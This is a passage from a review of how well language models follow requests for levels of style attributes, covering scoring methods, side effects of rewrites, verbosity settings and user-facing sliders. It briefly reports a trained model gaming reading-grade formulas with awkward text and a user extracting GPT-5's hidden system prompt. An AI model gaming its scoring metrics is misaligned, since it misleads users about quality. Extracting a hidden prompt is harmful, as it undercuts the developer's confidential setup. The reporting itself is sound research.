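Rank correlation shows only whether a higher request produces more of the attribute. Suppose a reader scores five answers on the scale from 0 to 4:

| Requested level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the answer | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The answers are in perfect order, so the correlation is 1. But every answer misses its requested level, by 1.44 on average, and most readers wouldn't notice any difference between neighboring answers. In *GenCtrl*, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about a quarter of the scale, while the answers from the Qwen model of that size in Labroo and colleagues' experiment were in nearly perfect order of formality.

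The judge's instructions widen this gap. GPT-4.1 had to choose one of the two answers, so a barely noticeable difference earned as many points as an obvious one. The answers could share a point only if GPT-4.1 changed its verdict when their order changed. In one published set of Llama stories, the answers for persuasiveness 2 and 3 are identical, but the judge would still have had to name one as more persuasive each time.

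The correlations also don't show how often a single answer had both requested levels. Each one measures only how well the answers are ordered on one attribute, so both can be high even when few answers have both levels right. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) makes this point about older methods for controlling sentiment and topic. It counts the texts in which both are correct, instead of averaging the two success rates, and finds weaker control than for a single attribute. If each of two levels were right in 70 percent of answers and the errors were independent, only 49 percent of answers would have both right.

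Labroo and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4.1, by showing three people its rankings for six sets of answers, one for each attribute, and asking whether they agreed. Full agreement counted as 1 and partial agreement as 0.5, and the total was 14 out of 18. Seeing the ranking first probably made the participants more likely to agree than if they had ranked the answers themselves. Each person saw only one ranking for clarity, and none of the six came from the two-attribute test. This is too little evidence to show that the judge can rank clarity reliably.

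### More requests and stronger models

Labroo and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Larger versions usually did better. With no second request, the correlation for clarity in stories was 0.22 for Gemma with 4 billion parameters and 0.92 with 12 billion. A second request didn't always make smaller models do worse. With Llama 3B, the correlation for formality in descriptions rose from 0.59 to 0.72 when the prompt also set assertiveness. Current frontier models may therefore have much better control, but the experiment can't show how much two requests still interfere with each other in those models.

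*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* extends the test to three simultaneous requests, although on a small model, Qwen3-8B. The requests specified levels from 1 to 7 for 35 style attributes, and a GPT-5.4 judge scored the answers on the same scale. The paper reports the slope, which is how many points the judged score rises for each extra level requested. A slope of 1 means that the steps are the right size on average, which rank correlation doesn't measure.

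| Attributes requested together | Slope with numbers in the prompt | Slope with adjusted token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

When the prompt included numeric targets, moving from the lowest target to the highest should have raised the judged score by 6 points. It raised the score by about 2.7 points when the prompt set one attribute, and by about 1.6 points per attribute when it set three at once. The other method leaves the numbers out of the prompt. For each attribute, it calculates how an instruction such as "be formal" changes the probability of every possible next token, scales that change up or down, and then adds the scaled changes together. This almost eliminated the loss of control from adding a second attribute, but not from adding a third.

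The combinations contained different attributes, so harder attributes in the larger groups could explain part of the decline. The scores are also uncertain. Ratings from another model judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed only moderately with human ratings of 126 answers (kappa = 0.41).

Interference also occurs when both attributes have exact formulas. Zhou and colleagues asked newer commercial models for a word count and a reading level together. In pilot runs the passages tended to be too short, and the shortfall grew as the requested reading level got easier. They therefore requested 420 words to get 300 at the easiest level, and retried if the length was still wrong. The fairly accurate word counts in their results partly reflect these corrections. They didn't test each request alone, so the size of the interference is unknown.

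Attributes that are closely related inside a model can interfere even more. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to try to make Llama 2 7B warmer and less sycophantic at the same time, but its warmth score fell from 61.5 to 30.0 percent. When they removed the overlap between the two vectors, warmth fell only to 43.0 percent, with the same reduction in sycophancy. They attribute part of the remaining loss to a real connection between the two traits. On the newer Qwen3 8B, removing the overlap helped with some combinations and made others worse.

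## Measuring what changes that the user did not ask to change

A request can also change an attribute that the user never mentioned. Someone who asks for a more difficult text, for example, may get a more formal one too. Researchers who score only the requested attributes can detect interference between them, but to detect these side effects they must score other attributes as well. Chang and colleagues, from the University of Michigan, Microsoft Research and Netflix, designed a test that does this and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

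### Four attributes scored by fixed rules

Chang and colleagues had models rewrite existing texts and scored each text on four attributes before and after the rewrite. They rescaled the scores so that the middle 95 percent of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novel excerpts and plot synopses spans the range from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Rule | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid grade, from sentence length and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
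| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score, from the parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average number of words before repetition passes a set limit | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Word count | 78 | 1,509 |

The formality score reflects the idea that formal writing depends less on context, so it names things where casual speech says "she" or "that":

formality = (A − B + 100) ÷ 2

A is the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and B is the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections. A text with A = 55 and B = 35 scores 60.

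Chang and colleagues chose rules over model judges because a rule always gives the same text the same score and anyone can check it. With a model judge, an apparent side effect could be the judge's mistake. They also had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, compare originals with rewrites. Its judgments matched the direction of change measured by the rules more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing: 84 percent of cases for length, 73 percent for reading difficulty and for formality, and 67 percent for lexical diversity.

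The drawback of this choice is that a rule measures only what it counts. Shuffling the sentences of an explanation could ruin it, yet its reading grade, formality and length would stay the same. A reading-grade formula therefore can't measure clarity, and it may be a poor measure even of difficulty. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) cites three earlier studies that question the reliability of Flesch-Kincaid scores, and instead measures the share of unfamiliar words and the number of separate facts.

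### Splitting the error in two

The total error is the distance between the target and the output. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the request, which they call miscalibration, and a part across it, which captures side effects. Write s for the source text's position, t for the target and o for the output:

error = length of (t − o)

miscalibration = length of the part of (t − o) along the request ÷ length of (t − s)

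side effects = length of the part of (t − o) at right angles to the request ÷ length of (o − s)

Miscalibration is thus a share of the change the user requested, and side effects are a share of the change the model made.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. That would raise the text from about grade 6 to grade 10. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty, which is about grade 9, and 0.7 for formality, which is clearly more formal than the original.

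error = √((0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.4 − 0.7)²) = √0.10 = 0.316

miscalibration = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25

side effects = 0.3 ÷ √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.3 ÷ 0.424 = 0.71

The model covered three quarters of the requested distance, so its miscalibration is 0.25. It also changed formality as much as it changed difficulty, so it moved at 45 degrees to the request. The side-effect score is the sine of that angle, which is 0 if the model moves only along the line of the request and 1 if it moves only at right angles to it.

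This score is harder to interpret when a request covers several attributes. Suppose the user wants difficulty and formality both to rise by 0.4, and the model raises only difficulty. The side-effect score is still 0.71, because the model again moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction, even though it changed nothing the user wanted to keep. In the main experiment, every request covered three of the four attributes, so the scores mix true side effects with uneven progress on the requested attributes.

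### Results from 2,048 requests

Chang and colleagues gave each of 64 source texts 32 different goals. Each goal changed three attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. They spread the source texts as evenly as possible over the whole attribute space, so that an unusual request, such as "more formal but shorter", counted as much as a common one.

The prompts left out the numeric targets. A template put each goal into words, using "slightly" for a change below 0.2 and "much" for one above 0.5. Chang and colleagues sorted targets and results into the same bands for scoring, so a model didn't lose points for missing an exact number. The prompt also told the models not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward.

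On the first attempt, Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.452 and GPT-4.1 had 0.429. Choosing levels at random would have given 0.770. Returning every text unchanged would have given roughly 0.7, judging by the size of the requested changes, so the models closed only a little over a third of the distance to the targets. An error of 0.45 spread evenly over the four attributes would put a text off by about 2 school grades, 6 points of formality, 19 points of lexical diversity and 320 words.

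Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects barely decreased with size. The lowest median for a single attempt was 0.718, from Llama-3.3-70B, which means the change was about 46 degrees off the requested direction. Moving in a random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

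### Why harder texts came out more formal

Chang and colleagues examined requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, to see the direction of the unrequested changes. Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites tended to move from easy and informal towards difficult and formal, as if difficulty and formality were one attribute.

A model with this habit should do worse when the user wants one quality to rise and the other to fall, and Llama-3.3-70B did. Its median error was 0.535 on these requests, compared with 0.404 when the user wanted both to rise or both to fall. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models in the study also did worse on requests for opposite changes.

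A text can score as both formal and easy to read, because the reading grade depends on syllables and sentence length, while the formality score depends on parts of speech. In practice, many edits change both scores. Asked to make a casual Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read, Llama 3.1 8B replaced pronouns with nouns and short words with long ones. A friend from high school became an acquaintance, and the party became a gathering. Formality rose from 41.2 to 64.0, but the reading grade, which should have fallen, rose from 6.0 to 13.2.

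These unrequested changes could come from ordinary writing, where difficult texts are often formal, or from the models themselves. To investigate, Chang and colleagues analyzed the many rewrites that Llama 3.1 8B had produced for each request. They calculated how much of each score the source text and the request could explain, then checked whether the unexplained parts were correlated. Several attributes rose together in the source texts, but many of these correlations reversed in the unexplained parts. They conclude that the model adds correlations of its own. The analysis was small and covered only one model, but the reversals are evidence against the idea that the model simply reproduces the correlations in its source texts.

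### Better prompts and repeated attempts

Rewording the prompt mainly helped Llama 3.1 8B make changes closer to the requested size. Chang and colleagues added specific editing advice, asked the model to plan its edits first, and in one version stated the request on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding advice and dropping the instruction not to change anything else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. That instruction may have made the model too cautious to make the requested changes. Some wordings also reduced side effects slightly, but none reduced them to a low level.

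Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404 and a side-effect score of 0.673, better than any model's single attempt. A small model can therefore write suitable rewrites, but it seldom does so on the first attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts left it at about 0.25 or higher. The method also needs a scoring rule to choose a rewrite, and the same rule is then used to grade it.

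### Training on the error itself

Since good rewrites were possible but rare, Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make them more common. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked for a change in only one at a time. This also makes the side-effect score unambiguous, because any side effect is now a change in the attribute that should have stayed the same.

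Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 rewrites for each of 3,072 training requests. Training used only the eight with the smallest error, which it made more likely, and the eight with the largest, which it made less likely. The table gives averages for 1,024 requests about 64 texts the model had not seen in training.

| Version of the model | Error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
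| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole error cut it from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the best of 128 attempts. All of the improvement came from miscalibration, while side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's prose gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table shows that this figure belongs to the best of 128 attempts.)

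The low starting figure for side effects is misleading, because the untrained model often changed almost nothing. It returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests. In the earlier example, a copy would stay at (0.3, 0.4). It would score 1 for miscalibration, because it made no progress toward the target, and 0 for side effects, because it made no unrequested changes. The untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986, close to what copying every text would give. After training, the model no longer copied any text. Side effects are measured as a share of all movement, so keeping that share nearly constant while making much larger changes is a better result than the table suggests.

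Rewarding only one part of the error made the other part worse. If only miscalibration counts, the outputs (0.7, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.9) are equally good in the example, because both reach the requested difficulty. The model can then make a text harder in whatever way is easiest, including by using much more formal vocabulary. If only side effects count, the output (0.1, 0.4) is perfect because formality hasn't changed, even though the text became easier when the user wanted it harder. Its miscalibration is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The model trained this way had an average miscalibration of 1.463, which is worse than leaving every text alone.

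The trained model also learned to score well on the formulas. When it rewrote the Reddit post, it used longer words but offset them by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. Formality rose to 53.7, and the reading grade fell slightly, from 6.0 to 5.8. But the rewrite describes the writer's crush as an individual in whom he has a romantic interest, which few people would find easier to read than the original.

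Another request was to make a news story about a talent show judge much less formal. The untrained model copied the story, while the trained model added words such as "like" and "totally", raising the share of interjections from 0.1 to 7.4 percent. This brought formality down almost exactly to the target. The chatty sentences were also longer, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. That increase counted as a side effect, although a reader might not have found the slang any harder to read.

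Chang and colleagues also tested requests that mentioned both attributes, which the model had not been trained on. Before training, the average side-effect score was 0.216 when difficulty and formality had to move together and 0.330 when they had to move apart. After training, the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. The researchers take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the gap shrank mostly because the score got worse when the attributes had to move together. When they had to move apart, it improved by only 0.013.

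### Whether a companion change is an error

Counting every unrequested change as an error assumes that the user wanted everything else to stay the same. This was true in the study, because the prompt said so. The assumption is also reasonable for a developer who offers separate settings for difficulty and formality, since each setting should change only the quality it controls. But an ordinary user who asks for a simpler explanation may well expect other things to change too.

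Panigrahi and August asked 16 people, mostly researchers in science and engineering, to explore unfamiliar topics with a chatbot whose answers came in five levels of complexity. When the participants lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. Keeping the length constant would have been wrong for those 12, and no single rule about length would have suited all 16. Explaining a technical idea in plain words can also take more space, so a simpler answer is sometimes longer.

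Researchers could separate errors from expected changes by having skilled editors make the same texts harder and measuring how much more formal the texts become. Only a larger shift would count against the model. Another option is to give formality a weight near zero in the squared-distance formula if the user doesn't care about it. The reinforcement learning in Chang and colleagues' study treated both attributes as equally important, and the reasoning behind its reward assumed that they are independent and that every target is reachable.

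Models also don't reliably make the other changes that users want along with the one they asked for. Panigrahi and August had recent models write five versions of the answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The table shows how often each measure rose at all four steps from the simplest version to the most complex.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
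|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra reasoning | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The standard is strict, because five versions in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 times. Length changed most reliably, but it mattered to fewer participants than jargon did. In most cases, GPT-5.1 used less jargon for the senior researcher than for the postdoctoral researcher, when it should have used more. When the audiences ranged more widely, from a child to an expert, Claude with extra reasoning got the order of jargon right for 80 percent of questions.

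### How models from 2026 change a text

The newest models that Chang and colleagues tested date from spring 2025. Later studies, which used other measures, suggest that much stronger models still make unrequested changes in style. Van Nuenen (*Voice Under Revision*, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of the writing. One prompt asked the models to improve the story, one only to rewrite it, and one to improve it while keeping the author's voice.

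When the three models were asked to improve a story, each of the 13 features changed in the same direction across all three. On average, contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent. Words became 8.5 percent longer, and lexical diversity, measured as Chang and colleagues did, rose by 53 percent. The prompt that only asked for a rewrite had nearly the same effects, so the word "improve" did not cause them.

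Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32 percent, but lexical diversity still rose by 35 percent. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least under every prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed them most. These results fit the earlier finding that a prompt can reduce side effects without removing them, though "the author's voice" is much vaguer than a list of attributes to hold constant.

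Some of the changes would not have shown up on any of Chang and colleagues' four scales. The revised stories used fewer words such as "because" and more abstract nouns such as "realization". They also contained more phrases in which the narrator looks back on events, which made the narrator seem more distant from them.

### Changes in meaning and ability

The most serious side effect of a rewrite would be a change in what the text says. Van Nuenen compared originals and rewrites using a program that turns sentences into numbers, found similarities between 0.84 and 0.90, and concluded that mainly the style had changed. But in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models essays that people had written in 2021, together with expert feedback, and found that the models significantly altered the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar.

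An average similarity score can be high even if one important word has changed. *RephQA* describes models that sometimes left out qualifiers when simplifying answers to public health questions. The reading grade would improve, but the advice might no longer be accurate and could do harm.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) found that model judges often miss such changes in a heavily edited text. It showed four judges each altered passage twice, once with only the alteration and once within a broader rewrite. The judges wrongly approved the alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was within a rewrite. DeepSeek rejected a bare change from "often" to "always" but approved it within a rewrite, though its explanation mentioned the change and called it minor. A checklist greatly reduced the errors. With it, three of the judges approved at most one altered passage each, while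 Gemma still approved 19 of 80.

The reading-difficulty program by Zhou and colleagues at Tampere University guards against lost content with a rule. Before accepting an edit, it calculates how much of the original has survived:

fidelity = 0.45 × share of names kept + 0.35 × share of numbers kept + 0.20 × share of keywords kept

The rule rejects edits that score below 0.72, and the texts it finally accepted averaged 0.92 to 0.93. It stops a model from simplifying a text by deleting its facts. But Zhou and colleagues point out that it would accept a change from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent".

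Methods that edit a model's internal state can have side effects beyond the text's style and meaning. For example, a steering vector could reach its target without changing other attributes of style, but still make the model worse at arithmetic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steered models with unsteered ones on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and safety.

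The strongest models can keep some things unchanged while correcting a text if a program tells them exactly what is wrong. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models up to eight chances to correct a text, with a complete list of the remaining errors each time. In one task, the text had to reach an exact word count and keep certain words and phrases. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.6 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 percent, but Qwen3 14B succeeded in only 15.6 percent. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4 percent, so size does not fully explain the difference. It still did better than other small models, by 42 to 77 percentage points, when it started from the same drafts.

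These tasks are easier than avoiding side effects in general, because someone had already listed what had to be preserved and a program could check it. A developer could give the same kind of feedback on formality or lexical diversity by scoring the source text first and reporting any change in the score after each revision. Jiang and colleagues tested only lengths, required words and similar constraints, so their results don't show whether the leading models could correct unwanted changes in style as reliably.

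## Verbosity settings and sliders given to users

The controls in commercial products are much coarser than the scales in these experiments. OpenAI gives developers three levels of verbosity, and ChatGPT users can ask for more or less of a few qualities, such as warmth. Researchers have also built sliders with finer steps and watched small groups of people use them.

### OpenAI's three levels of verbosity

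OpenAI announced its verbosity setting in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Developers choose low, medium or high for each request to the model, and medium is the default. Explicit instructions in the prompt override the setting, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every level, although the paragraphs can be longer or shorter.

OpenAI illustrated its low, medium and high verbosity settings with three answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The low answer has 87 words and the medium one has 95, but the medium answer adds how steeply scattering depends on wavelength. The high answer has about 270 words and also covers haze, polarized sunglasses and the skies of Mars.

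OpenAI also published token counts for two other prompts in *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, using the smaller model GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

OpenAI concludes that the setting "reliably scales" length and depth without making answers less correct. The counts rise with each level, but they come from only one answer to each prompt at each level, which is too little to show reliability. The increase also varied by task. Going from medium to high multiplied the count by 1.5 for the poem and by 2.5 for the program.

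These token counts are a poor measure of how much text the reader sees. The poem written at the low setting has about 190 words, which would normally take about 250 tokens, so the 560 tokens counted probably include hidden reasoning. The poem more than doubled in length from low to medium, but the token count rose by only half.

In the programming example, the verbosity setting changed the code as well as the explanation. At the low setting, the model wrote a short script that sorts the numbers and measures the time. At the high setting, it added command-line options and a choice of two sorting methods, neither of which was in the prompt. A developer who raises verbosity to get a fuller explanation may also get a more complicated program.

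The three levels may correspond to numbers in a hidden prompt. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) published text that a user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted from GPT-5. The text set "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale where 1 means the minimum needed to satisfy the request and 10 means as much detail as possible. Like the official setting, the number was only a default. Willison could not confirm the text but suspected it was accurate, because a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT before.

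In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user gave the numbers as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 5 for high. The thread began with a complaint that the low setting had no effect when the model's reasoning was off. Both accounts are unofficial and may describe different versions of the prompt. If they are roughly right, OpenAI's setting puts a numeric request in the prompt, the steps between levels are uneven, and "high" is only halfway up the scale.

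The verbosity setting was still in use in late 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Deployment checklist* describes it as the main way to balance brevity against completeness. The checklist advises developers to use the setting for the usual level of detail, and the prompt for the content, structure and length that a particular task needs.

The same verbosity level can produce answers of different lengths on different models. In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6 is more concise by default than GPT-5.5, so an old instruction such as "Be concise" can make its answers too short. In *Using GPT-6*, it says GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed answers with lists and tables. Developers who care about length have to measure it again when they change models, as they did with SteerLM when the training data changed.

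### More, default and less in ChatGPT

Since December 19, 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to adjust warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and the use of headers and lists. Each can be set to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the choice in the current chat and in new ones.

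Users can also pick an overall style, such as Professional, Candid or Quirky. OpenAI explains in *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* that a saved memory, such as a past request for serious and professional answers, can weaken or override this style. Instructions during a conversation can do the same. ChatGPT may therefore seem to ignore a setting because of something the user typed months earlier.

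ChatGPT's "more" and "less" options specify directions, like the weights in DPA, but they start from the model's default. A user who chooses more warmth gets more than the default amount, whatever that is, and can't ask the next model for the same level. Four settings with three choices each allow 81 combinations. No published test seems to show how much each setting changes the answer, or whether asking for more warmth also makes ChatGPT more enthusiastic.

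None of the four settings controls how complex an explanation is, so a user who wants plain language has to ask for it in words. For tone, OpenAI advises developers to describe particular choices, such as when to acknowledge a problem and whether to end with a sign-off, because labels such as "friendly" are ambiguous. ChatGPT's warmth setting is also a label like this, though OpenAI can train its models on what the label should mean.

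### Length and level of detail

Length is the number of words in an answer, and level of detail is how much information it contains. A 100-word answer can contain five facts, or one fact with an introduction and some reassurance. It is easy to check whether either answer has been cut to 50 words, but only the second can be cut that far without losing information.

For short answers, OpenAI advises developers to list what the model must keep, such as the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next step. The model should first cut introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background. These instructions are more useful than a verbosity score to someone who knows which details matter, but each kind of task needs its own.

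Models have become much better at meeting requirements that a program can check. On COLLIE, a benchmark that asks for text meeting set constraints, OpenAI reported 65.8 percent for GPT-4.1 and 99.0 percent for GPT-5. Newer commercial models also came close to the requested word count in the Tampere experiment. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always reached an exact count when it was given a list of the remaining errors after each attempt.

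A developer who needs an exact length should have software count the words and tell the model how far the answer is from the target. No such count exists for level of detail. Software could check whether an answer includes required facts, but somebody first has to choose those facts.

### Scaling a phrase up or down

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* describes Malleable Prompting, a tool that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. If a user asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs with a comparison table, the tool can turn "funny" into a slider, the number of paragraphs into a counter and the table into a switch. Users can also choose alternatives, such as a different audience, from menus.

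Counters and menus simply replace words in the prompt. For a slider, the software runs the model twice at each token, once with the phrase and once without it. It then scales the difference between the two results:

log p(x) = log p₀(x) + λ × [log p₁(x) − log p₀(x)]

Here p₀(x) is the probability of the next token x without the phrase, p₁(x) is its probability with the phrase, and λ is the slider value. The software rescales the results so that the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1.

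Suppose a model is starting an email and can choose only between "Hi" and "Dear". It picks "Hi" 80 percent of the time without a style instruction and 50 percent of the time with "Be formal". The instruction cuts the odds of "Hi" against "Dear" from 4:1 to 1:1, and each further unit of λ divides the odds by 4 again.

| Slider value λ | Odds of "Hi" against "Dear" | Probability of "Hi" | Probability of "Dear" |
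|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 1/16 | 6% | 94% |

The slider has seven positions, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. At 0 the phrase has no effect, and at 1 the model behaves as it would with an ordinary prompt. Equal steps don't have equal effects. Going from 1 to 2 adds 30 percentage points to the probability of "Dear", but going from 2 to 3 adds only 14, because at 2 the model already picks it most of the time.

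With several sliders, the software adds up the scaled differences. The formula contains no target and nothing scores the finished text, so λ only sets how strongly the output is pushed, like the strength of a steering vector. The method's advantage over steering vectors is that it works for any phrase a user types, without anyone having to collect examples first.

At every token, the method runs the model once for each slider or switch, plus two more times. Three sliders take five runs, though a graphics processor can do them at the same time. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so the researchers used an open model, Qwen3-8B. Outside developers couldn't use the method with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *Deployment checklist*, OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities when a model is reasoning, and Astra's reasoning can't be switched off.

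### What one step of the slider changes

The researchers compared their method with prompts that gave the level as a number, such as formality 2 out of 7. They used 100 writing prompts and 30 sets of one to three attributes, and GPT-5 mini rated how strongly each answer showed each attribute. Ideally, each step up the seven-level scale would raise the rating by 1 point. The average increase was 0.61 points with scaled probabilities and 0.32 points with numbers in the prompt.

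The advantage is probably real, because a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave similar averages of 0.58 and 0.31. Its exact size is less certain, because GPT-5 mini agreed only moderately with the human ratings (kappa = 0.41), which came from three of the researchers.

A bigger problem is that *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* tested a wider range than the slider offers. In the test, λ ran from −10 to 10 in steps of about 3.3, so one step was longer than the whole final slider. The researchers set the slider's limit at 3 because the effect stopped growing at about 3.33, and they left out negative values because users would find them hard to interpret. The figure of 0.61 therefore doesn't show how much an answer changes when a user moves the slider by one position.

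Results also varied by attribute. Each step up in the requested level raised the anger score by 0.17 with numbers in the prompt and by 0.81 with scaled probabilities. For tenseness, the figures were 0.10 and 0.99. But scaling did worse than prompting for friendliness (0.10 against 0.34) and warmth (0.25 against 0.40), and the score for generosity fell slightly as the requested level rose. This may be because chat models are friendly by default, so an instruction to be friendly changes few probabilities. ChatGPT lets users adjust warmth, among other qualities, so a product with such settings could not rely on scaling for all of them.

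Users can click a control to see which words it encouraged or discouraged. To check these highlights, the researchers changed the slider value and recalculated the probability of each token in the same text. The probability of highlighted tokens changed in the expected direction 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for tokens without a highlight. For tokens marked as discouraged, the figure was 58.1 percent, so those highlights were barely informative.

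### Twelve people match a text

To test whether the controls help people, the researchers asked 12 participants, who all used chatbots daily for writing, to reproduce target texts. One task was an email about a schedule change, written first for a colleague, then for a manager, then for a client. The other was an explanation of language models for three audiences, from technical readers to middle-school students. Each participant did one task with Malleable Prompting and the other with an ordinary chat window, both running on Qwen3-8B.

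A rater checked each text against four requirements, such as a formal tone or bullet points, without knowing which system had produced it, and a second person reviewed the scores. Texts made with the controls met an average of 3.61 requirements, compared with 3.31 for texts made with ordinary chat. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the study was small and ordinary chat already did well.

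The scoring also provides little evidence about numeric levels. It counted a text as either formal or not, so a slider set to slightly formal and one set to very formal could both earn the point. The systems also differed in more than their controls. Malleable Prompting used GPT-5.3 to suggest preferences for users to add to the prompt, and it displayed earlier versions as a branching diagram. Participants kept at least some of the suggestions in 21 of their 24 first prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from better prompts.

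Participants felt more in control of the output when they had the controls. They rated their ability to adjust it at 5.92 out of 7, compared with 4.00 without them. One participant described asking the ordinary chatbot to shorten a text by about half and getting one only a fifth as long as the original. The participant could only add more adverbs to the request and try again.

The types of control that people created show which preferences they thought of as levels.

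| What the control changed | Sliders | Switches | Menus | Counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 143 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Content to include or leave out | 33 | 83 | 30 | 3 |
| Format | 46 | 34 | 11 | 11 |
| Length | 53 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Audience | 2 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Nearly 90 percent of the controls for tone were sliders. Participants mostly used switches for content, such as whether to include a piece of information, and menus for the audience. They made three times as many sliders as counters for length, even though it is the easiest quality to count. They may have wanted a shorter answer without having a number in mind.

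The software influenced these choices. It could detect preferences automatically, and its instructions classified words such as "formal" and "concise" as suitable for sliders, so a participant could accept a suggested slider without considering a counter. Participants' later behavior still suggests that sliders suited them. They moved each slider an average of 2.4 times, but changed each switch or counter only about 0.5 times.

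### Preferences for content

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, tested sliders for what a chatbot recommends. Their slider runs from −100 to 100 between two opposites, such as budget and luxury, and sets the strength of a steering vector in Gemma 2 9B. They compared it with two other ways of setting the same number:

- In the calibration version, the user compares pairs of answers before the conversation begins, and the software narrows the range after each choice.
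- In the learning version, the software estimates from each message how dissatisfied the user is and in which direction to move.

Fourteen people used all three versions and an ordinary chatbot, each chatbot for a different task. They looked for a gift, planned a trip to Paris, chose recipes and picked a restaurant. Beforehand, they rated their preferences from 1 to 10, and Bo and colleagues converted these ratings to the scale from −100 to 100.

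| Version | Setting on the same side as the stated preference | Average gap from the stated preference | Correlation between setting and answers | Correlation between stated preference and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86% | 27.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibration | 86% | 41.4 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learning | 57% | 50.1 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary chatbot | – | – | – | 0.03 |

The slider worked best overall. People set it fairly close to their stated preference, and the chatbot's answers changed with it. The researchers scored answers by how similar they were to Yelp reviews of, for example, expensive and cheap places.

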